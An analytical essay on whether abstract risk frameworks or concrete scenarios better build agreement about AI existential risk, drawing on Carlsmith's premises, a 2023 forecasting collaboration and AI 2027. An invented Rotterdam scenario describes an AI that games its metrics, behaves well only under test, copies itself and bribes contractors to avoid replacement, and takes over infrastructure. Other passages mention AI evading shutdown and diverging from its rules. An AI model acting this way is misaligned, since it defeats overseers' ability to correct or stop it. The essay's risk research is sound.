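# Abstract Frameworks and Concrete Scenarios in Building Agreement on AI Risk

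## Two ways to argue about AI risk, and what counts as lasting agreement

People disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) could become, most sharply about whether it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent collapse. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sorts the most prominent voices into three camps. One camp warns that advanced AI could end humanity and wants strict international control of it. Accelerationists see AI as a source of abundance and regulation as the danger. Critical scholars reject both visions and point to harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and racial bias.

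AI researchers also disagree widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on OpenAI's board, puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a leading argument for such fears rests on a premise its defenders have not established.

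Governments and companies have to act while the disagreement continues, so people keep trying to bring the sides together, mostly with two kinds of material. An abstract framework is a general account of a risk in premises, categories, probabilities or equations, with no particular course of events. A concrete scenario is a specific, dated or staged story of how events could unfold, which people read or act out. One person may well use both. In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development, and then described a particular way it could happen. The more gripping or more rigorous of the two kinds may not be the one that produces lasting agreement among experts and officials.

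### One claim in two forms

As a framework, the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2050 could be a chain of five steps. The probability of each step assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Ruth and Omar, two invented people, each estimate these probabilities.

| Step | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers build AI systems that plan and act better than the best human experts in most fields | 0.8 | 0.8 |
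| 2. Companies and governments put such systems in charge of important work with little supervision | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3. Some of the systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and tests fail to catch it | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4. Those systems gather money, computers and influence for themselves and do serious damage | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5. People fail to regain control, and the loss is permanent | 0.4 | 0.1 |
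| All five steps (the product) | about 6.7% | about 0.56% |

Ruth's total is twelve times Omar's. Unlike the totals alone, the steps show where this difference comes from. Her number is three times his at step 3 and four times his at step 5, and they agree on the other steps. Steps 3 and 5 are therefore their cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute. Omar's total would rise to about 1.7% if he adopted only Ruth's number for step 3, or to about 2.2% if he adopted only her number for step 5. Discussing whether companies will hand important work to AI would change neither total, because they already agree on that step.

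The same claim as a scenario might run like this:

> In 2031 a developer releases an AI system that plans better than any human staff. A shipping group in Rotterdam is losing contracts to rivals that already use it, so the directors let the system run purchasing and scheduling almost unsupervised. The system has learned to keep its delivery scores high by any means, and it behaves well whenever testers are watching. When the managers decide to replace it that autumn, it rents servers through shell companies, copies itself onto them and bribes two contractors to keep the machines running. Copies in other firms do the same. By the time governments respond, the copies run the ports, the payment systems and much of the power grid. No government can shut them down without starving its own cities, and people never regain control.

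The story contains all five steps, but it also includes Rotterdam, a shipping group, the year 2031 and two corrupt contractors, and each of these details makes it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call the reason the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. The probability that A and B both happen can never exceed the probability that A happens, because every case of "A and B" is also a case of A (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)).

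Suppose Ruth thinks the catastrophe, if it comes, has a one-in-five chance of starting in a shipping firm and, if it starts there, a one-in-four chance of starting in 2031. Her probability for the story is then 6.7% × 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.34%, which is a twentieth of her probability for the general claim. The bribes in the story lower it further.

Many readers will nonetheless find the story easier to believe than the table. Tversky and Kahneman found this pattern in experiments with both students and professional forecasters. They explain it partly by how people reason about causes. When people are given a plausible cause, they think of how likely the effect would be if that cause occurred, and this higher probability raises their estimate of both happening together.

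None of this counts against Ruth's 6.7%. Any detailed story about 2031 is improbable, including one in which AI turns out fine. It would be a mistake to judge the risk by a vivid scenario, or to dismiss the risk because the scenario is improbable.

### The case for each form

Carlsmith (2021) wrote the best-known chain of this sort in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It has six premises, beginning with the feasibility of powerful AI systems that can plan and ending with the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He held the numbers "very lightly", but used them because a phrase like "significant risk" is too vague for other people to disagree with.

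When the case for AI risk is laid out as a chain of premises, a critic can dispute one premise without dismissing the whole worry. Thorstad does this with instrumental convergence, roughly the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He contends that the argument needs a strong version of this idea, and that the usual defences support only a weaker one.

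Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried the same thing on a whole public debate. They used several language models to break guests' statements about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair. They looked for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if people settled all the others. About 40% of the root disagreements concerned cause and effect, about 26% forecasts, only 19% present facts, and 11% values.

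One of the pairs Koçak and colleagues studied was Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superhuman AI is impossible. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure, which is close to Ruth and Omar's fifth step. Koçak and colleagues worked only from interviews, so the two men never had to answer each other. The researchers expect that mapping a disagreement, which does not by itself resolve it, will help onlookers more than the disputants.

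Advocates of frameworks also value their broad coverage. Ruth's 6.7% covers every route through her five steps, in any industry and any year up to 2050. A conditional forecast, a probability that assumes some other event happens, is equally broad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel of AI experts' answers to two such questions, collected in May and June 2026. The experts' median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within some five-year period before 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. The panel did not have to say how the deaths would happen. If one chain of steps leaves out some routes to disaster, people can write others. The research group AI Impacts lists ten arguments for existential risk as short sets of premises with counterarguments, some about AI systems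 with bad goals and others about people using AI to build weapons.

Carlsmith acknowledges that splitting an argument into a chain of steps can also distort the estimate. People may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so give the later ones too low a probability. The total also depends on how many steps the argument is split into. Someone reluctant to put any step above 90% will end at 35% at most after ten steps, even for something close to certain. Carlsmith treats his total as a lower bound because the catastrophe could happen without one of the premises being true. He replies that a single overall guess has the opposite fault, since it hides how many things have to happen.

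*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. The group found such a problem while drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before AI systems overtake the best human programmers. The writers noticed that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and changed their own policy priorities to match. Someone can believe for years that a treaty would reduce the risk without noticing this problem.

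They also criticize the goal of beating China to human-level AI. Anyone writing the next chapter of a scenario must decide what the United States does with a lead of perhaps one year, and "win the race" doesn't specify that. Tversky and Kahneman warned about scenarios, but they also allowed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges several drawbacks of scenarios. A story follows one path, so it would read oddly if the government nationalised an industry "with 38% probability". Readers cannot tell which details matter, so debates get stuck on minor ones. Writers can grow more confident merely because they have been specific. The group's biggest worry is anchoring, in which one story becomes the starting point for all later thinking. Brookings (2020) also warns that anchoring is more likely when planners rely on a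 single scenario.

Writing several scenarios recovers some of the breadth of a framework. The British government's science office, GO-Science, did this in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures for testing policies. But a set of scenarios takes much longer to read than one, and an official may have only ten minutes.

### Two kinds of agreement, and four tests

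Agreement can mean two things. Belief agreement is when people's estimates of how likely or how bad something is move closer together. Policy agreement is when people back the same action or text, whatever their estimates. If Ruth lowered her estimate to 3% and Omar raised his to 2%, that would be belief agreement. If they kept their original estimates and both supported compulsory outside audits of AI companies, that would be policy agreement. Omar might well support audits even with his estimate at half a percent, because that is a large risk when everyone's life is at stake.

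People who agree about the size of the risk can still disagree about policy. If two people both put the risk at 6.7%, one may want to halt AI development while the other wants a faster national programme so that a hostile government doesn't develop the technology first.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in Asterisk, was written jointly by people who expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade and people who expect gradual change like that brought by electricity. Despite this disagreement, they all backed transparency requirements for the most advanced developers, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

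Lasting agreement, of either kind, survives delay, counterarguments and new events, and it influences people's decisions. Researchers can test whether it survives delay by asking the same people the same questions weeks or months later. They often ask the same questions before and after an intervention (a pretest and a posttest), but a posttest on the same afternoon may capture little more than a first reaction. To test whether agreement survives counterarguments, they can have a capable opponent argue the other side, then measure how much agreement remains. People who have heard only one side may have been persuaded by the speaker's skill rather than by the argument.

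New events are a subtler test of lasting agreement. If new evidence should change everyone's mind, people who change their views together still agree, and the agreement fails only if the evidence divides them. The joint essay in Asterisk shows how the two kinds of agreement can differ here. Its writers also shared a forecast that AI systems would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI exceeded that forecast in 2026, at least in mathematics, but the case for audits never depended on it.

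The hardest test to apply is whether agreement changed decisions about a budget, a law, a treaty or a company's rules. Officials seldom record what persuaded them, and a change of government can produce or undo a policy regardless of what anybody learned in a workshop.

### Why it is hard to isolate the form

Suppose a group of officials spends a day acting out the Rotterdam story, a group of academics spends an hour on the five steps, and the officials agree more at the end. The officials had seven more hours of conversation and different content, since shell companies and bribes appear nowhere in the table. Perhaps a retired general ran their session and a graduate student ran the other. Any of these differences, rather than the scenario format, could explain the greater agreement.

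Audiences differ too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was about 50%, against 5% among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Likely reasons for the gap include self-selection, changes in the wording and the two years between the surveys. Agreement in such an audience is a poor guide to what would happen among sceptical officials. Carlsmith noticed that the people he talked to most about AI risk were also heavily selected for worrying about it.

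A clean comparison would randomly assign people to hear the same claim as either an abstract argument or a concrete scenario, from the same speaker and at the same length, and would question them again months later. Meetings of experts and officials rarely work that way, so most of the evidence about them reflects the combined effects of the form, the rest of the material, the people and the time spent.

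### Demonstrations

People also change their minds because of demonstrations, which are observed events or test results. If researchers caught a current AI system concealing its goals from testers, Omar might raise his estimate at step 3 above 0.2, and readers of the Rotterdam story might stop thinking of its well-behaved system as fiction.

People can still interpret the same event in opposite ways. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds, shortly after the AI company Anthropic had chosen to withhold its Mythos model. Forecasters who expected early restrictions took Anthropic's decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected late ones argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action.

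Koçak and colleagues' results suggest why demonstrations could help and why their effect is limited. Accumulating evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts, and research can narrow those about cause and effect. Together, these make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk. But test results describe present systems, and most of the argument is not about present facts. Omar can accept every result and still keep his 0.1 at step 5, because no test on today's systems can show whether people would regain control of much stronger ones.

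## The 2023 forecasting collaboration between AI sceptics and concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute began trying to narrow the disagreement in 2022 with a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 169 people took part between June and October. Eighty were superforecasters, people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts. The organisers gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to share persuasive arguments.

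The AI experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's views. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the gap on AI was much wider. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

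The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed a smaller and more intensive project partly to test these explanations. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a peer-reviewed article on the work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

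### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

The project ran through April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together under moderators, show that they can state each other's views fairly, and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. The institute began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

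The institute chose the two groups because their views on AI risk were far apart, so their medians are weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The organisers also looked for people who were good at collaborating, which should have made agreement easier.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, against 31 for the concerned group. The sceptics were asked to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century*, which argues that AI could make this century decisive for humanity, and most of them attended question sessions with risk specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which in this project meant questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would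 shift their forecasts for 2100. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and allotted about an hour each to four others.

The collaboration's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined that as extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Under this definition, a disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

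| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell. Five of them raised their forecasts for substantive reasons, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs.

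Most of the narrowing therefore came from the concerned side, and the debate explains only part of it. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts cited this reaction, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Only two of the other three gave reasons connected with the arguments. One had learned that the arrival of humans was less deadly for related species than expected, and the other now gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive.

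Agreement based on recent news can disappear when the news changes. For example, someone who lowered a forecast because American and European regulation looked likely would have good reason to raise it again if the regulation failed to arrive.

Small shifts are common in this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had collaborated with their opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

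### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues set out four possible reasons for the persistent gap. One was poor engagement, which was the critics' explanation. The others were different expectations about the years up to 2030, different expectations about the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

To check for misunderstanding, the researchers asked everyone at the end to list the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists matched well. Concerned participants could report that sceptics thought extinction would require many unprecedented failures in a row and that killing every human would be very hard. Sceptics could report the concerned group's arguments that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend (the alignment problem), that progress had outrun predictions, and that competition might make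 companies careless.

The sceptics' account of the concerned position left out a claim from the concerned group's own list, that *survival* would require many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out the omission.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because being able to list an argument is a fairly low bar, as they acknowledge, and some participants on both sides still felt that the other group had misunderstood them. But after 80 hours, it is hard to argue that the sceptics simply hadn't heard the case for concern.

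### What a crux is worth

The institute used two measures of how much each crux mattered. The first, *value of information*, is how much one person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to a crux. A good crux must have a real chance of resolving either way, and its answer must shift the forecast.

Call the main question U and the crux C. The measure compares the new forecast with the old one in each case and weights the two cases by their probability:

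VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here D is the improvement a forecaster expects from using the better-informed probability p instead of q, measured by the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. The logarithms are base 10. Rosenberg and colleagues preferred logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%.

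The collaboration's example is an invented forecaster, Alice, who puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if it does not, that forecast falls to 15.7%.

- If it happens, D = 0.28 × log(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log(0.72/0.80) = 0.00797.
- If it does not, D = 0.157 × log(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 × log(0.843/0.80) = 0.00266.
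- VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045.

Learning the answer to U itself would be worth 0.217 to Alice on the same scale, the maximum for any question. Her crux is worth about 2% of that, which would still have ranked it among the concerned group's better questions.

*Value of discrimination* applies the same idea to two people, measuring how much their disagreement should shrink, on average, once they learn the answer to a question. Here the disagreement between forecasts a and b is D(a, b) + D(b, a), which is roughly the sum of what each person would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right.

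The strongest crux on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The institute paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and this question ranked first for 49 of the 121 pairs. The median pair is Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group (all names are aliases).

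| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Gap on the log measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The institute combines such figures by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which here gives 22.2%. The expected gap on the log measure is then 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466, about 5.3% below the present 0.493. Reducing the 22.7-point gap by that percentage leaves about 21.5 points, so the institute's headline is that its best crux would close about 1.2 points of the gap. A plain weighted average of the gaps in points gives 21.7, so by that method the crux would close only one point.

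The table also shows, as the headline figure does not, that Blake and Yael end up further apart if testers find the dangerous abilities, because Yael's forecast rises sharply and Blake's barely changes. They move closer only if testers don't find those abilities and Yael's forecast falls. The gap is expected to shrink because both of them think this second outcome is more likely.

### Why no crux did better

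Arithmetic is part of the reason that sceptics with very low forecasts expect only small movements. A forecaster at 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up above 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

The answers to some questions would not change people's forecasts of existential catastrophe. Flint, a sceptic, gave a 75% chance that a robotic AI system would be able to assemble a complicated model car by 2030, but put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1.1% whether or not it could. For six of the questions, the median person in both groups expected the answer to teach them nothing about the risk. These included the much-debated questions of whether American economic growth would average 4% or more and whether the US government would require testing before companies release AI systems.

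The larger difficulty was that the two sides would be persuaded by different evidence. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would have raised their median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to 5% by 2030. Among questions that would be settled by then, the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would have halved their own estimates. The median sceptic gave no weight to whether those researchers changed their minds.

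That question would widen the disagreement on average, because Riley and Claire both thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried. Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers did and rise to 33.8% if they did not. The estimate of Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way.

Rosenberg and colleagues don't think the participants were merely deferring to their friends. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, something must have happened that would probably convince you too. But a crux that depends on anyone's judgement does little to bring the two sides together when each trusts only its own judges.

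Each group had 11 people, so much of the detailed ranking of questions is unreliable. The institute tested the rankings by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the original ones, allowing repeats. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but among the sceptics, the order of most questions below the first few was largely noise.

### Would demonstrations have worked better?

Sceptics said repeatedly that real-world evidence would persuade them but theoretical arguments did not. Their forecasts partly support this. If METR or a similar group found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%. Two escalating disasters caused by AI would raise the median to 1.3%. Both would be large increases for the sceptics, but would still leave them far below 20%.

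The kind of demonstration also matters, because a laboratory result that everyone expects can't settle much. One question concerned four peer-reviewed examples of AI models, in different domains, adopting the sub-goals that instrumental convergence predicts. The median person on each side would not have changed their forecast in response. Gus, a sceptic, had already reviewed a paper claiming such a result and expected more of them. Ume, from the concerned group, thought the effect was easy to produce.

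People may also not know what would change their minds. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about escalating disasters, their median forecast for existential catastrophe, if the disasters happened, was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, below their initial forecast. Concerned forecasters also often expected the adoption of particular policies to have little effect on their views, but political attention to AI then changed the views of several of them within weeks.

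### Changing the question

After a participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period, the institute ran a survey. It covered extinction through AI, whether intended, accidental or through human misuse, and two lesser disasters: the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Median chance of at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
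|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns do not add up exactly because medians do not add.)

On the original question, the concerned group's median forecast was more than 150 times the sceptics'. When the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of harms, the concerned median was only a third higher. Eight weeks of argument had narrowed the gap far less than this change of question did. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result, under the heading that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

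The survey, however, revealed beliefs that participants already held and the narrower question had not captured; nobody changed their mind to produce this agreement. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 answered "never". Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision to build powerful AI but hold it back from wide use.

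The agreement also leaves out timing, which officials need most. A 20% risk after 2200 and a 35% risk before 2100 call for quite different budgets this decade. Forecasts for 3023 are also very uncertain. Most evidence on human forecasting skill comes from questions about the next two years, and participants in both groups said they had little trust in their own long-range numbers.

The two groups might have agreed more easily on policy than on forecasts. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". Another called 1% a high risk. The project measured forecasts, so there is no way to tell how many of the 22 participants would have supported the same measures.

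### Long chains and missing stories

The two groups differed most deeply over what counts as good evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate theories about the future usually fail. The concerned group was more willing to trust arguments with several steps, and started from the record of what happens to other species when a more intelligent one arrives.

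Teshi, a concerned participant, described how the two habits lead to different estimates. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. Concerned participants list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. With invented figures, four failures at 50% each give a 6% chance of extinction, while three safeguards at 60% each give a 22% chance of survival, and so a 78% chance of extinction. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they use different events, and each shifts the estimate towards the outcome whose requirements were not listed.

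This is a serious problem for the hope that frameworks will bring people together. Ruth and Omar, in the earlier example, could find their cruxes because they accepted the same five steps, but the 2023 participants often disagreed about which steps belonged in the chain or whether to trust such a chain at all.

Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about which group had the better case. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to supply a theory, so the concerned group relied on long arguments because of the position it was defending. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to convince people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is too weak. That reply would be stronger if the institute had chosen the sceptics at random from good forecasters, but it chose people who already put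 the risk below 1%.

The participants' remarks leave it unclear whether a concrete scenario would have done better. Yael listed the "lack of very concrete story for everybody dying" among the sceptics' best arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn sceptical readers that the concerned group could not always say exactly how it expected threats to unfold. A detailed scenario would answer that complaint. But Blake, the sceptic in the median pair, dismissed the other side for "gaming out doom-loop scenarios" that would have little to do with reality, and a concerned participant counted distrust of stories among the sceptics' strongest points.

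The project's results can't distinguish between these possibilities, because no participants received a scenario in place of the forecasting questions. The project also had no comparison group that went without the discussions, and it collected final forecasts at the end of the eight weeks without repeating them months later. Its intensive exercise, built on probabilities and cruxes, produced little agreement in belief between people chosen because they disagreed. Whether acting out the Rotterdam story for eight weeks would have produced more is unknown. The institute lists how different "stories" influence each group's forecasts among its questions for future research.

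### The same dispute without the disputants

Koçak and colleagues compare their podcast study with this collaboration. Both projects suggest that moral values play only a small part in disputes over AI risk.

The podcast study's best evidence comes from comparing what the speakers disagreed about with what they talked about. If people disagreed at random about everything they said, about 29% of the root disagreements over existential risk would concern cause and effect and 11% would concern forecasts. Both kinds were clearly more common than that, and disagreements about forecasts were more than twice as common as expected by chance. Disagreements about present facts were only half as common as expected.

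Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments by mechanism. The most common story among pessimists, told by 12 speakers, was of a superintelligent system pursuing goals that leave no room for people. Optimists replied that there is no credible near-term path to such a system, or that AI, being designed by people, lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. On this account, the two sides disagree about whether AI is an artefact its makers can predict or a process they cannot keep up with.

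This overlaps with what the 2023 participants argued about, and it is encouraging that two such different methods agree. The method might miss values that podcast guests leave unsaid. Koçak and colleagues answer that their models also reconstructed unstated premises, and that eight weeks of direct argument gave participants ample opportunity to reveal hidden values.

Their scheme sorts premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causes and values, but a belief such as "arguments with many steps are usually wrong" fits none of these comfortably. Such a belief was one of the main things dividing the two sides in 2023. New research may not bring people together if they disagree about how to weigh evidence.

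### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the 2022 forecasts can now be checked, and those on AI were poor. The median superforecaster had expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. It happened in 2025. Superforecasters had given that a probability of 2.3%, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, which also reports that the domain experts were 2.5 times as accurate on AI benchmarks. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up, which found that both groups had greatly underestimated progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

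These scores are relevant to the 2023 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters from the tournament. They argued in part that 2100 is too soon. James, one of the sceptics, said he would see the risk very differently if the question concerned the 22nd century or later. If progress is faster than people like them assumed, that argument weakens. Their other arguments would still stand, including that killing everyone is difficult and that societies would probably respond to warning signs. Rosenberg and colleagues do not settle how much accurate forecasts about 2030 should increase trust in a person's forecasts about 2100.

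Most of the collaboration's cruxes, including the METR question, run until 2030, but one already looks settled. It asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on both of those lists, was proved with AI in November 2026. A panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy makes the formal judgement, but on a plain reading the answer is yes.

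The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%, so the sceptics were less surprised. Neither group had thought it would matter much. In 2023 the median concerned participant put the probability of existential catastrophe at 20% if the question resolved yes, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%, the same as the two groups' forecasts at the end of the project.

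## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, a scenario and a framework compared

Some of the 2023 sceptics complained that the concerned group could not describe how a catastrophe would unfold, while others distrusted any such description. By coincidence, two texts suited to these different readers came out a fortnight apart in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with a dated timeline, in which AI overtakes people at every mental task by the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives general reasons to expect AI to change society over decades. Seven months later, people from both teams signed the joint essay backing audits and transparency rules.

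### How the AI Futures Project built its story

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario that correctly predicted sweeping controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He founded the AI Futures Project to produce a sequel, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging.

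The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a scenario in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. After finishing one ending, the writers added a second, more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They say that they aimed to predict accurately and that the story is not a recommendation. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts that each added detail made the story less probable, but he thinks specific hypotheses are still worth working through.

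The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses its AI systems mainly to speed up its own research.

| Milestone | Date in the story |
|---|---|
| AI does the best human coder's job, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| AI does the same for every mental task in AI research | August 2027 |
| AI is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 |
| AI is much better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 |

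A feedback loop drives these dates. In early 2026 OpenBrain's systems make its work on algorithms 50% faster. The speed-up is tenfold by June 2027 and fiftyfold by September. AI 2027 assumes that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. Since AI doesn't yet speed up the supply of computers, a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress about 5.5 times as fast (½ × 10 + ½ × 1).

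In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. By September, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, has goals that differ from the company's written rules, because OpenBrain mostly rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only in a narrow area. The leading Chinese company is two months behind. OpenBrain can keep using a system it has reason to distrust or give up its lead, and the scenario splits at this choice into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

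### How Narayanan and Kapoor built their framework

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote "AI as Normal Technology" for a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms. They present it as a statement of their worldview and do not try to answer every objection. The essay centres on four successive stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws and reorganised firms. They argue that benefits and harms come mostly from the later stages, and that each stage has its own speed limits.

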